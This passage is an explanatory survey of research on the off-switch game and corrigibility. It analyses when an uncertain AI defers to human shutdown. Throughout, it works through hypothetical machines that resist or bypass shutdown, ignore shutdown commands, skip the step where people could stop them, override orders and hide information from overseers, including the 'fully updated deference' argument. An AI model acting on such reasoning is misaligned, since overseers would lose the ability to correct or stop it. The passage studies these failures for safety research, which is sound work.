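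The first term measures how much the robot gains because the person's corrections depend on U. The slope π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better, and E[π′] is its average over the robot's belief. This average is high if the chance of approval rises steeply over the range where the robot thinks the plan's value lies. If the person is no more likely to approve good plans than bad ones, E[π′] is zero or negative and the robot can't gain by asking. The term includes the variance σ² because a responsive person is more useful to a robot that is more uncertain about U.

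Suppose, for example, that the person misjudges the plan's value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, and approves it if the result is positive. With μ = 1, the rounded figures are:

| Robot's standard deviation | Person | σ²E[π′] | Expected loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reliable | 0.704 | 0.309 | 0.396 |
| 2 | Misjudges | 0.530 | 0.362 | 0.168 |
| 0.5 | Reliable | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
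| 0.5 | Misjudges | 0.043 | 0.314 | −0.271 |

The same fallible person gets to decide when the robot is quite unsure, but not when it is fairly confident.

Bell curves simplify the mathematics, but the dam agent's belief looks nothing like one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that for any belief, bell-shaped or not, and any pattern of human error, the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

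Let a be the chance that the person wrongly refuses a good plan, and b the chance that they wrongly allow a bad one. Asking is then worth G(1 − a) − Lb. This is more than the value of acting at once, G − L, whenever

L(1 − b) > Ga.

The left side is the expected harm the person prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit the person mistakenly blocks. If the residents near the dam err equally often in both directions, asking is better than acting only if their error rate is below 5/14.95, or about 33%. The agent would still ask residents who refused nearly half of the good plans, provided they never approved a harmful one. If they never refused a good plan, asking could not be worse than acting, however many bad plans they approved.

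A tolerance of 33% is high. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which the tolerance is much lower. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answers are always right. If they are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. He tolerates so little error because he has little to lose by booking, whereas the dam agent's possible loss is enormous.

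Even the dam agent defers only when it expects asking to be worth more than acting at once, not whenever asking is safer. If the residents are wrong 40% of the time, asking them is worth 3.97 and acting at once is worth 4.95, so the agent diverts the river without asking. This raises the chance of destroying a valley they value from 0.2% to 0.5%. The agent accepts the extra risk because the residents would otherwise block a lot of useful water and power by mistake.

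Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. A robot that defers has to accept the answer, whereas the agent in Good's theorem hears the answer and then makes its own choice. The condition above shows when the difference matters, because asking beats acting exactly when a refusal would change the robot's mind. If the residents err 10% of the time, a refusal raises the probability that they value the valley from 0.5% to about 4.3%. Diverting the river is then worth about −34, so the agent would accept their decision even if nothing forced it to. If they err 40% of the time, a refusal raises the probability only to about 0.75% and the plan still looks worthwhile, so an agent that was free to choose might divert the river anyway.

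### How uncertain to make the machine

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why designers should not make a machine as uncertain as possible, even though more uncertainty gives it a stronger incentive to wait. They imagine a designer who builds a robot for customers with varying preferences and uses market research to estimate how those preferences vary. The robot also receives a noisy indication of what its own customer wants. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat this indication as less reliable than it is.

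In the calculations for this game, the robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies. More uncertainty further strengthens its incentive to wait but reduces the value it produces. The loss is steeper when the robot has more plans to choose from, because it must first pick one to propose, and the person can veto a bad proposal but can't suggest a better one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. This is less reassuring than the theorem for rational people, in which the robot waits however confident it is, as long as it sees some chance of being wrong. When the person is fallible, the robot's confidence can determine whether it asks or acts, so the designer has to get the level of uncertainty about right. The researchers also expect oversight to become harder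 to maintain as machines face more complex decisions.

### Learning preferences from choices

The original game starts with a robot that is already uncertain, and leaves out how it formed its beliefs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add this step in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the message is a list of the person's choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the list to estimate the person's utility function. It then decides whether to replace the current recipe with a new one at once, do nothing, or defer to the person.

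The person may be boundedly rational, which means that they choose sensibly within the limits of their time and attention. Benavoli and colleagues model this as random error, which matters most when two options are almost equally good. They prove the following about deferring:

| | Robot is certain of the person's utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | As good as the best alternative | Always optimal |
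| Boundedly rational person | Never optimal | Optimal if the robot's uncertainty is large enough relative to the person's errors |

Real people are boundedly rational, so the bottom row applies to them. The robot must be uncertain about their preferences to defer to them, but uncertainty alone isn't enough.

Benavoli and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated utility function and a message of 30 noisy choices. They compared four ways of estimating the utility function. One kept only the most probable function, and the robot that used it never deferred. The other three kept at least an approximate distribution, and the robots that used them sometimes deferred. The simulations confirm the theorem but are not independent evidence for it, since they share its assumptions.

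Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should not estimate human utility with a model, such as a neural network, that provides no measure of uncertainty. The proof does not cover a neural network with a reliable estimate of its own uncertainty.

They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for representing an irrational person as someone who sometimes tries to minimise their own utility, which is an odd way to describe a mistake. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, because when there are only two possible answers, a person who picks the wrong one does the same thing whatever the reason. The more substantial complaint is that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' version never learns anything about the person's preferences.

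Benavoli and colleagues also consider what happens if asking loses some utility, for example by taking up the person's time. A robot that is certain then never asks, even if the person is perfectly rational, because it was indifferent about asking even without the loss. An uncertain robot asks only if Δ exceeds the loss. The dam agent would accept a loss of almost 5, but the robot with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would stop asking a reliable person at a loss of 0.005, so a positive incentive can be too weak to have any effect.

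The same researchers' later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, finds a problem with the way developers collect preferences. Annotators who compare two answers from a language model usually have to pick one, even if they find the two incomparable. They may pick differently on different occasions. A robot that assumes everyone can rank every pair will treat the inconsistency as error, rate their judgement as less reliable, and have less reason to defer to them. The paper suggests letting annotators say that they can't choose.

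### Making a machine indifferent instead

Before the off-switch game, researchers had tried to design a machine that doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very capable AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong proposes removing its reason for trying.

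Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study a simple version of this idea. Their machine has one utility function that applies if the programmers press a shutdown button, and another that applies if they don't. These are hard to balance. Suppose the machine's task is worth 10 to it, there is a 20% chance that the programmers will press the button, and the machine can prevent this by giving up 1 unit of utility. If shutting down is worth less than 5, the machine will prevent the press. If it is worth more than 10, the machine does better when the button is pressed, and might do something harmful to make the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general, and that setting the value of shutdown equal to what the machine could otherwise have achieved removes them in their simple model. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*,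 proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a button press, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong later showed that some learning algorithms eventually learn to behave as they would have if nobody had ever interrupted them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and only in the long run.

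An indifferent machine and an uncertain one differ most clearly when the switch is broken. A working switch is worth 5 to the dam agent, so it would give up anything less than that to repair a broken one, while an indifferent machine would give up nothing. Soares and colleagues think a "corrigible" machine, one that cooperates with attempts to correct it, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, but indifference doesn't give a machine a reason to do either.

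On the other hand, an indifferent machine has an advantage in an emergency because it would stop whether or not it trusted the judgment of the person pressing the button. It would stop for a toddler as readily as for an engineer, even if it was certain that stopping was a mistake.

Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about the utility function and doubted that it would be enough. They imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, expecting to be able to complain if it does something alarming. The machine is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would try to find out. But it would still resist being turned off by people who wanted it to stop drugging them. In the off-switch game, L is zero here because every reward function the machine considers likely rates drugging people above shutdown. The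 objection is fair for this kind of uncertainty, and avoiding the problem depends on the machine's prior over reward functions.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes giving shutdown instructions lexical priority, so that obeying them would outrank any gain from the task, however large. Designers then wouldn't need to balance two rewards. The drawback is that the machine would no longer weigh obedience against anything else, including the harm of stopping at a bad moment.

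### What the argument assumes

The theorem that Δ is never negative rests on more than uncertainty. Its premises are:

- The machine's aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, and it thinks that its plan might be either better or worse than shutdown. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that machines will by default treat their goals as settled, in which case the argument doesn't apply to them. It offers this as a conjecture with serious rivals.
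- The machine maximises expected value and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer to avoid free information. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in many realistic problems, so a machine might reasonably doubt that it will do it correctly.
- The person knows whether the plan is better than shutdown and decides accordingly. If they make mistakes, the machine has to be uncertain enough to outweigh them, and its estimate of their reliability has to be about right. Hidden information can also undermine deference: in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), even machines that assist perfectly rational people sometimes avoid shutdown.
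- The person's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.
- Asking costs less than Δ, and the question doesn't change what the person wants.
- Shutdown is available and has the value that the machine assigns to it, even where stopping does harm, as with the surgical robot.
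- The game lasts for one round, so the machine doesn't go on to learn so much about the person that it no longer needs to ask.

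## When the machine misjudges the person or one side lacks information

The dam agent asked the residents because it thought there was a 0.5% chance that they valued the valley. If the people who wrote its prior had never thought about valleys and had given that possibility zero probability, the expected loss L would be zero and the agent would have no incentive to wait. If the agent also thought that the residents might refuse by mistake, it would expect to do better by diverting the river without asking.

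The residents couldn't change the agent's belief afterwards either, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The agent would take a petition, a lawsuit or a crowd at the sluice gates as further evidence that the residents make mistakes.

A very small prior is less dangerous than a prior of zero because objections can still raise it. Suppose the residents answer wrongly 1% of the time. The agent stops asking them once the probability that they value the valley falls below about one in ten thousand. But if that probability starts at one in a hundred thousand and somebody objects without being asked, it rises to about 0.1%. A second, independent objection raises it to about 9%, and the agent leaves the river alone.

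### A shutdown command that the machine ignores

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which this kind of error is disastrous. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name of the assistance game. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. The person gives an order, and the machine infers θ from it, allowing for a small chance that the person made a mistake.

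There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the machine calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This machine is uncertain about θ and updates on the evidence, but its possible values for the risky action don't include the true value of −50.

In 5% of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1. Those cases lower the person's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can raise it, because no outcome is worth more than 2. Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, after the machine has started on the risky action but before any harm occurs. The result is the same, because the faulty machine calculates an expected value of at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the order.

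Carey notes that, with a trivial change to the example, a wrong prior would cause the same trouble. The off-switch theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the machine's posterior is correct. A shutdown command is most needed when something in the machine is wrong, and the same fault may make the machine ignore the command.

If the designers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown commands, the game becomes worth playing again. The person can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one anyway. This yields 1 with a sound machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. However, the faulty machine will skip the step where the person could order a shutdown if it can, because it would have to obey.

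Carey tries two ways of removing this motive. A large reward for shutting down makes even a machine that works properly shut down, so no work gets done. Making the machine indifferent to shutdown works if the bypass leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if the machine gains slightly, for instance by reusing the shutdown button's parts.

Russell's broad prior would avoid such omissions, but Carey argues that no machine could do Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible value functions. Designers will have to use approximations, any of which may contain a bug or a misunderstanding. He would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that people can check rigorously. The machine should have no reason to remove it, and a slight reason to keep it, even if the prior and the reward function are both wrong. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance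 game but doesn't do so.

A broad prior is still useful because it lets evidence correct some of the designers' omissions. But it can't be the only safeguard, because it is part of the same software that may be faulty.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

Even a machine whose prior includes the true reward has to interpret what people do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which includes the person's skills, biases and lapses. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, which is all the machine observes.

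A chess player who nearly always wins may be a good player who wants to win, or she may want to lose and be so bad at it that she always picks the move least suited to losing. Both explanations predict the same moves in every game she will ever play, so watching more games can't show which one is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They assume that the machine has complete information about what the person would do in every situation, so a lack of data isn't the problem. They also include a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how badly a machine can do when the reward function is unknown. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could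 have.

The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that this doesn't help. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the player who wants to lose is about as simple as the player who wants to win. Three odd explanations are among the simplest of all:

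- The person wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and fails every time.

A realistic account of someone's preferences and biases is probably longer, because it would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is longer, and the argument about length also depends on using a reasonable programming language.

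Reversed preferences are a serious problem for the off switch, because the machine needs to learn from the person whether U is positive or negative. If the dam agent thought the residents were equally likely to choose well or exactly backwards, it would learn nothing from their answer. It would ask them only if it thought the probability that they choose backwards was below about 33%, the same limit as for ordinary mistakes. The first two odd explanations are less harmful. If the residents want nothing, no plan can hurt them, and if they want whatever they choose, the agent should let them choose.

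Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and propose building them into machines.

Deference may need only a weak assumption about how people choose. If the dam agent assumes that residents who stand to lose something they value will say so at least two times in three, and that they approve harmless plans about as reliably, it will ask them. It doesn't need to know why people overpay for chocolate. To serve the residents well in other respects, it would need a much more detailed account of how they choose, and errors in that account would probably leave their preferences imperfectly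 satisfied.

### When a machine overrides orders

A machine that can tell a person's mistakes from their preferences has a reason to disobey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants and then does whatever seems best. If the second robot's model of the person is correct, its expected result is at least as good as the obedient robot's in every round. It does better unless the person always orders the best action.

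All of the gain comes from the robot disobeying orders. If someone's orders are right 90% of the time, the robot eventually follows about 90% of them and does something better in the remaining cases. The gain is larger with people who make more mistakes, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are poorer evidence.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command can be a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or is a bug, as Carey argues. The answer depends largely on how good the machine's model is. Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations where the robot chose among ten actions and the person's preferences were weights on ten features of those actions. They then gave some robots the wrong list of features.

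A robot with irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct list, and eventually gained just as much. A robot that lacked some features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that simply followed orders.

Suppose the agent in the dam example can also divert half of the river, which yields half the water and power and leaves the valley intact. The residents order it to do this. An agent that knows only about water and power can't make sense of the order, because no weights on the two make half the river the best choice. If the residents want more water and power, it should divert the whole river, and if they want less, it should divert none of it. If earlier orders have shown that the residents like having water, the agent treats the new order as a mistake and diverts the whole river, which destroys the valley.

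Milli and colleagues suggest using such puzzling orders as a warning. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it also works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action given those preferences. With the right features, it nearly always would. If it often would have chosen differently, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it obeys all later orders. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without this check when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

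The test works for a robot that acts on the single set of preferences under which the orders are most probable. Benavoli and colleagues found that robots that kept only one estimate never deferred, but those robots formed their estimate before deciding whether to ask. The robot in the trial period receives the order first and fits its estimate to it, so it tends to agree with the order. Milli and colleagues find that misjudging how error-prone the person is doesn't change how such a robot acts, whereas it may change how the theoretically optimal robot acts.

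Carey describes a machine that would pass the test and still be dangerous. Its software records two actions as the same action, although one is better than the other. During the trial period, the person always orders the better one, and the machine predicts every order correctly. Once the machine begins to act for itself, it always performs the worse one, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the better action.

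This shows that each check covers only certain errors, but it doesn't defeat the remedy, which was meant to detect missing features. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should, in the long term, decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until the models are better.

### Options that a person cannot compare

A machine can also mistake a person's inner conflict for carelessness, as when annotators have to choose between answers they can't compare.

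*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves this by representing the person with several utility functions instead of one. Suppose a resident judges the diversion by its effects on her livelihood and on the landscape. Compared with keeping the river, the diversion scores 10 points higher for livelihood and 10 points lower for landscape, and she has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. When asked, she gives each a relative weight, which may vary from day to day. If the weight on her livelihood is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, she approves the diversion half the time.

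A machine that assumes a single utility function can explain this by supposing either that the options are almost equally good for her, so little is at stake, or that her answers are very noisy. Both explanations are wrong, because she gives up something important whichever option she chooses.

Someone who finds two options incomparable differs from a cook who can't taste the difference between two risottos, because a wrong choice hardly matters for the cook. The earlier result about deferring to boundedly rational people covers the cook, but extending it to incomparable options requires designing the machine without the assumption that people can rank everything.

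If people are allowed to select both options, the machine can learn several utility functions from their choices. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a simulated person had two utility functions and made 100 choices involving 60 options. The machine recovered both functions, apart from differences in scale that didn't affect any choice.

Such a machine can discard options that are worse by every standard. When none of the remaining options is better by every standard, it can detect the conflict but not resolve it. The usual argument for deferring is also weaker here, because little of what the machine learns from the resident's answer would still hold tomorrow. There may be a good case for letting her decide because the decision is hers to make, but a machine that maximises expected value gives no weight to that unless her preferences include it.

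### People who disagree

The standard assistance game has one person. If the utility functions belong to different people, there may be no single true reward for the machine to learn.

Suppose 60 of the residents are farmers who want the diversion and 40 live in the valley and oppose it. They all know exactly what they want. A machine designed for one person might treat their answers as a hundred reports about the same hidden fact. If it assumes that each answer has an independent 40% chance of being wrong, and starts out undecided, then 60 approvals and 40 refusals make it more than 99.9% sure that the plan is good and that 40 people made a mistake. If it asks more people and gets the same proportions, it becomes even more confident.

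A machine that represents each resident separately avoids this error but needs a rule for combining their preferences. If each farmer gains 1 from the diversion and each valley resident loses 5, the total is −140. A machine that adds up utilities would therefore leave the river as it is, while one that follows the majority would divert it. The machine can't learn which rule is right by observing the residents, because they may disagree about that too.

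Both rules have well-known problems. A person's choices determine their utility function only up to a change of scale, so multiplying all of a farmer's utilities by ten changes the sum without changing the farmer's choices. With three options, majority voting can produce a cycle that no utility function can represent, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Disagreement among people also undermines deference. A farmer who controls the off switch and votes for his own interests will approve a plan that is worth −140 to the group. For a machine that adds up everyone's utilities, he is as poor a guide as someone who often makes mistakes. If the machine is fairly confident of the total, it does better by bypassing him.

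People also have a reason to lie when the machine serves more than one of them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a single person does best by reporting their preferences honestly, since the machine's goal is to satisfy those preferences. But if all the farmers claim to gain 10 instead of 1, the total rises from −140 to 400, and the machine does what they want.

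These problems are less severe if the aim is only to avoid catastrophe. People who disagree about the river can still agree that the dam shouldn't burst, and a machine can act on that agreement without weighing a farmer's gain against a neighbour's loss. It could also refuse any plan that a sizeable group considers catastrophic.

But this gives every such group a veto, and sometimes both options will be catastrophic for someone. In a severe drought, the farmers might say that leaving the river alone would ruin them for good. Somebody then has to decide whose loss counts for more. People can settle in advance who decides and build the machine to respect that procedure, but they have to supply the procedure themselves, because the machine can't infer it from what each of them wants.

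### When a better-informed person is asked less often

Even with one person whose preferences are clear, the off-switch theorem assumes that the person knows whether the machine's plan is better than shutdown. But the machine may have seen something the person hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* lets each side observe only part of the situation and gives an example in which a machine helps someone delete files.

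The person's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, each with equal probability. The machine has obtained some code that is equally likely to be of type A or type B. It can see the type of code but not the version of the system. The person knows something about the version but can't see the type of code. Running the code has the following values, and not running it is worth 0:

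| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the person knows only whether the version begins with 1 or 2. If it begins with 2, the code always works, so the person approves it. If it begins with 1, the code does harm on average, so the person refuses. The machine does best by asking every time, which gives an average result of 1.

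Now suppose the person learns the full version number. They still refuse on 1.0, where the average value of the code is −2, and approve on 2.0. On 1.1, they now approve, because a gain of 3 outweighs an equally likely loss of 2. These decisions are right for type B code, but with type A code the person refuses on 1.0, where it would have helped, and approves on 1.1, where it does harm.

The machine can see when the code is type A, and it knows how the person will decide. If it asks about type A code, it gets −2 on version 1.1 and +3 on version 2.0. If it runs the code without asking, it gets the same results and also +1 on version 1.0. So it asks only about type B code, which gives an average result of 1.33, compared with 1.17 if it always asked.

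As in the original game, asking is worthwhile only if the harm the person prevents outweighs the benefit they block. With type A code, the less informed person blocked a gain of 1 but prevented a loss of 2. The better-informed person still blocks the gain but no longer prevents the loss.

The paper also has an example in which the machine defers less after *it* loses information. Such reversals happen only when each side has information that the other lacks. The machine can always defer without loss if the person has all of its information, and it never needs to ask if it has all of the person's information, including their preferences.

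One remedy is for the machine to say which type of code it has. If it can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person, and in this example the average result rises to 1.67. But communication can have the opposite effect when the machine has a limited number of possible messages. For any such number, the paper constructs a game in which allowing one more message takes the machine from always asking to almost never asking. Real machines will often face limits on what they can communicate, because a system that has examined a million lines of code can't convey everything it found to someone with five minutes to decide.

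In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt give four conditions that together ensure an assistance-game machine shuts down when a vigilant person would want it to. Two of them are that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Neither holds in the file example, because the machine doesn't know the version number and the person sometimes refuses good code.

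The machine avoids the off switch only when this benefits the person, but the paper argues that this is still a concern because the game's payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about. Bypassing people to gain a third of a point is helpful if the payoff table is right, but worrying if it omits something like the valley. The paper leaves open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Its model also covers only one round and assumes that the person is rational and that asking carries no penalty.

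### Assistants that hide information

A machine may also be able to influence what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever keep information from them. They call an action interference if it gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons a helpful assistant might interfere.

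One reason for an assistant to hide information is to send a signal. Suppose an assistant can't speak but can blank out one reading on a display. If both sides understand that a blank means "don't open the valve", the person loses the reading but gets a warning. Emmons and colleagues prove that such actions are sometimes necessary for the best result, even when the person plays perfectly. They also prove that there is always a best solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with what the person can learn. In this example, the person is better informed overall if they know what a blank means, but someone who takes the display at face value only loses a reading.

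An assistant might also hide information to find out what the person wants. Suppose it will be making someone's drinks for a year and doesn't know whether they prefer tea or coffee. Today's coffee is stale, and a label says so. If the person sees the label, they will choose tea whatever their usual preference, and the assistant will learn nothing. If the assistant hides the label, it will learn which drink they like, though they may get one bad cup. This incentive depends on the person thinking only about today's drink. Emmons and colleagues prove that it disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences.

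The remaining reason arises when people make mistakes. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, people choose wrongly most often when two options are close in value. Suppose one option is always better, by 3 points on some days and by 7 on others, with equal probability. In a standard version of the model, someone who knows which kind of day it is chooses wrongly about 5% of the time on 3-point days and almost never on 7-point days, or 2.4% overall. Someone who knows only that the average difference is 5 chooses wrongly 0.7% of the time. An assistant that uses this model to predict people's choices therefore has a reason to hide which kind of day it is.

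Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy becomes less certain about the world but can still form accurate probabilities. This is reassuring only if people know the policy, which seems unlikely for a complicated machine. In an experimental model, Emmons and colleagues also found that assistants with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere.

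Designers can remove the machine's reason to run secret tests on people by giving people a good way to state their preferences. It is harder to rule out the machine hiding details to prevent human mistakes, because that incentive comes from its model of how people make mistakes. If that model is wrong, the machine may withhold a fact that would have led the person to switch it off.

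## What remains of deference once the machine has learned a great deal

The dam agent asks the residents before diverting the river because their answer could prevent a mistake. Suppose it first spends a year reading the local newspaper, following council meetings and counting the people who walk in the valley, and the probability that the residents value the valley falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. The expected loss L, which is also what the agent gains by asking a reliable person, then falls from 5 to 0.5. If the question takes up time that the residents value at 1, the agent now diverts the river without asking.

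If the figure of 0.05% is accurate, the agent is right not to ask. In 2,000 such cases, asking every time would incur a total penalty of 2,000 and prevent one loss of 1,000. A smaller penalty would keep the agent asking for longer. At 0.01 per question, it would ask until the probability fell below 0.001%.

This all assumes that residents never make mistakes. When the probability was 0.5%, the agent would ask people who were wrong up to 33% of the time. At 0.05%, that limit falls to about 4.8%, so the agent would not ask people who are wrong 10% of the time, even if asking them is no burden.

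### The problem of fully updated deference

Yudkowsky and his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that learning will eventually end a capable machine's deference altogether. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. An article on the LessWrong site, *updated deference*, sets out the argument, which has five premises:

1. The machine values a person's decision only for the information it carries about the true reward.
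2. The machine can get this information in other ways, or already has it.
3. Once further evidence isn't worth collecting, the machine averages over whatever uncertainty is left and acts like a machine with a fixed objective.
4. The machine can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has finished learning.
5. The objective it ends up with is far from what people want.

If all five are true, the machine resists shutdown in exactly the situation where people most need to switch it off.

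The off-switch game supports the first premise, since its robot protects itself against lightning. On the second premise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the lack of other sources of information an important limitation of their model.

The dam agent shows how the second and fourth premises work together. Go back to the start, when the probability was 0.5%, and suppose that the residents are wrong 10% of the time. The agent expects that a year of study would give it the right answer 99% of the time. Ignoring the cost of the study, its choices have these values:

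- Asking the residents now and accepting their answer is worth about 8.5.
- Studying for a year and then leaving the final decision to the residents is worth about 8.9.
- Studying for a year and then deciding for itself is worth about 9.8.

The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.9 today to make sure nobody can stop it a year from now. It is as uncertain about the valley as ever, but it expects to become a better judge than the residents.

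The third premise can hold while the machine is still uncertain. Yudkowsky points out that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, and it may still have many.

The argument is alarming because of its fifth premise. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this premise with a machine that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.) The machine starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine concludes that people don't want blue paperclips and that the other two theories are now equally likely.

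Suppose that making the right product is worth 100 and making the wrong one is worth nothing. Suppose also that people would achieve 60 if the machine shut down and left them to pursue the right product themselves. The machine then sees these options:

| What the machine does | Expected value, by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| Keeps making blue paperclips | 0 |
| Picks red paperclips or yellow staples | 50 |
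| Makes half of each | 50 |
| Lets the programmer switch it off | 60 |
| Stays on, finds out which product is right, then makes it | 100, less the cost of finding out |

Without the last row, the machine would accept shutdown, even though it thinks people are much worse at making things than it is. It would accept shutdown even more readily if it had a million theories, because a guess would then be worth almost nothing. But the last option, asking people which colour they like, is still better than the rest. So the machine asks, learns that they like red, and covers the world in red paperclips. It has resolved all of its uncertainty, but none of its theories was right, because people don't want the world covered in paperclips of any colour.

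*Updated deference* considers whether designers could rescue the scheme by making the machine believe that it can't find out the right goal. But the machine accepts shutdown only because it expects people to pursue the right goal afterwards, and if they do, their behaviour reveals that goal. People might instead do something that suits every remaining theory of the right goal fairly well, which would reveal nothing, but a more capable machine could probably find something that suits all of the theories better. If what people do has no connection to the right goal, the machine has no reason to defer to them.

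The machine doesn't need to give people control of the switch in order to learn from their reactions to its plans. It might have to show them those plans, because people often can't say what they want until they see a specific one. But it could then listen to their objections and decide for itself.

A machine that knew everything about people's preferences could still lack facts about the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a machine might choose an action that a person knows would be disastrous. For example, an engineer might know that the river's new course runs over a gas main. The machine therefore has a reason to listen to people even when it is certain of their preferences, but that reason also weakens as the machine learns more about the world.

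### Russell's reply

Russell answered the argument in comments that the Astral Codex Ten post reproduces. He argued, among other things, that staying on to observe is itself a plan, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. If the plan could do any harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the machine does best to announce it and wait for a decision. If the plan is certain to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

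This works if the machine thinks that staying on might turn out worse than shutting down. In the paperclip example, it doesn't. Whichever of the two remaining theories is right, staying on leads to 100 and shutting down leads to 60. The machine therefore expects no loss from staying on and gains nothing by waiting for the programmer's decision. If it also suspects that the programmer might stop it by mistake, it does better by resisting.

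Russell also argues that the example depends on an absurd prior. The machine becomes certain of something terrible only because somebody assigned zero probability to every possibility except three kinds of office supplies. With a broad prior, the machine would gradually learn what people want, and would be cautious and ask permission along the way. Once it had learned people's preferences correctly, acting on them without asking would do no harm.

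He adds that a prior could even exclude the true reward, as long as it included a close substitute. If maximising the substitute gave people 99.9% of what they would get from the true reward, they would probably still be much better off than they could make themselves. The Astral Codex Ten post argues that a machine with a 0.1% error would resist shutdown like one with a large error. Both claims can be true, because resistance matters much less when there is little to correct.

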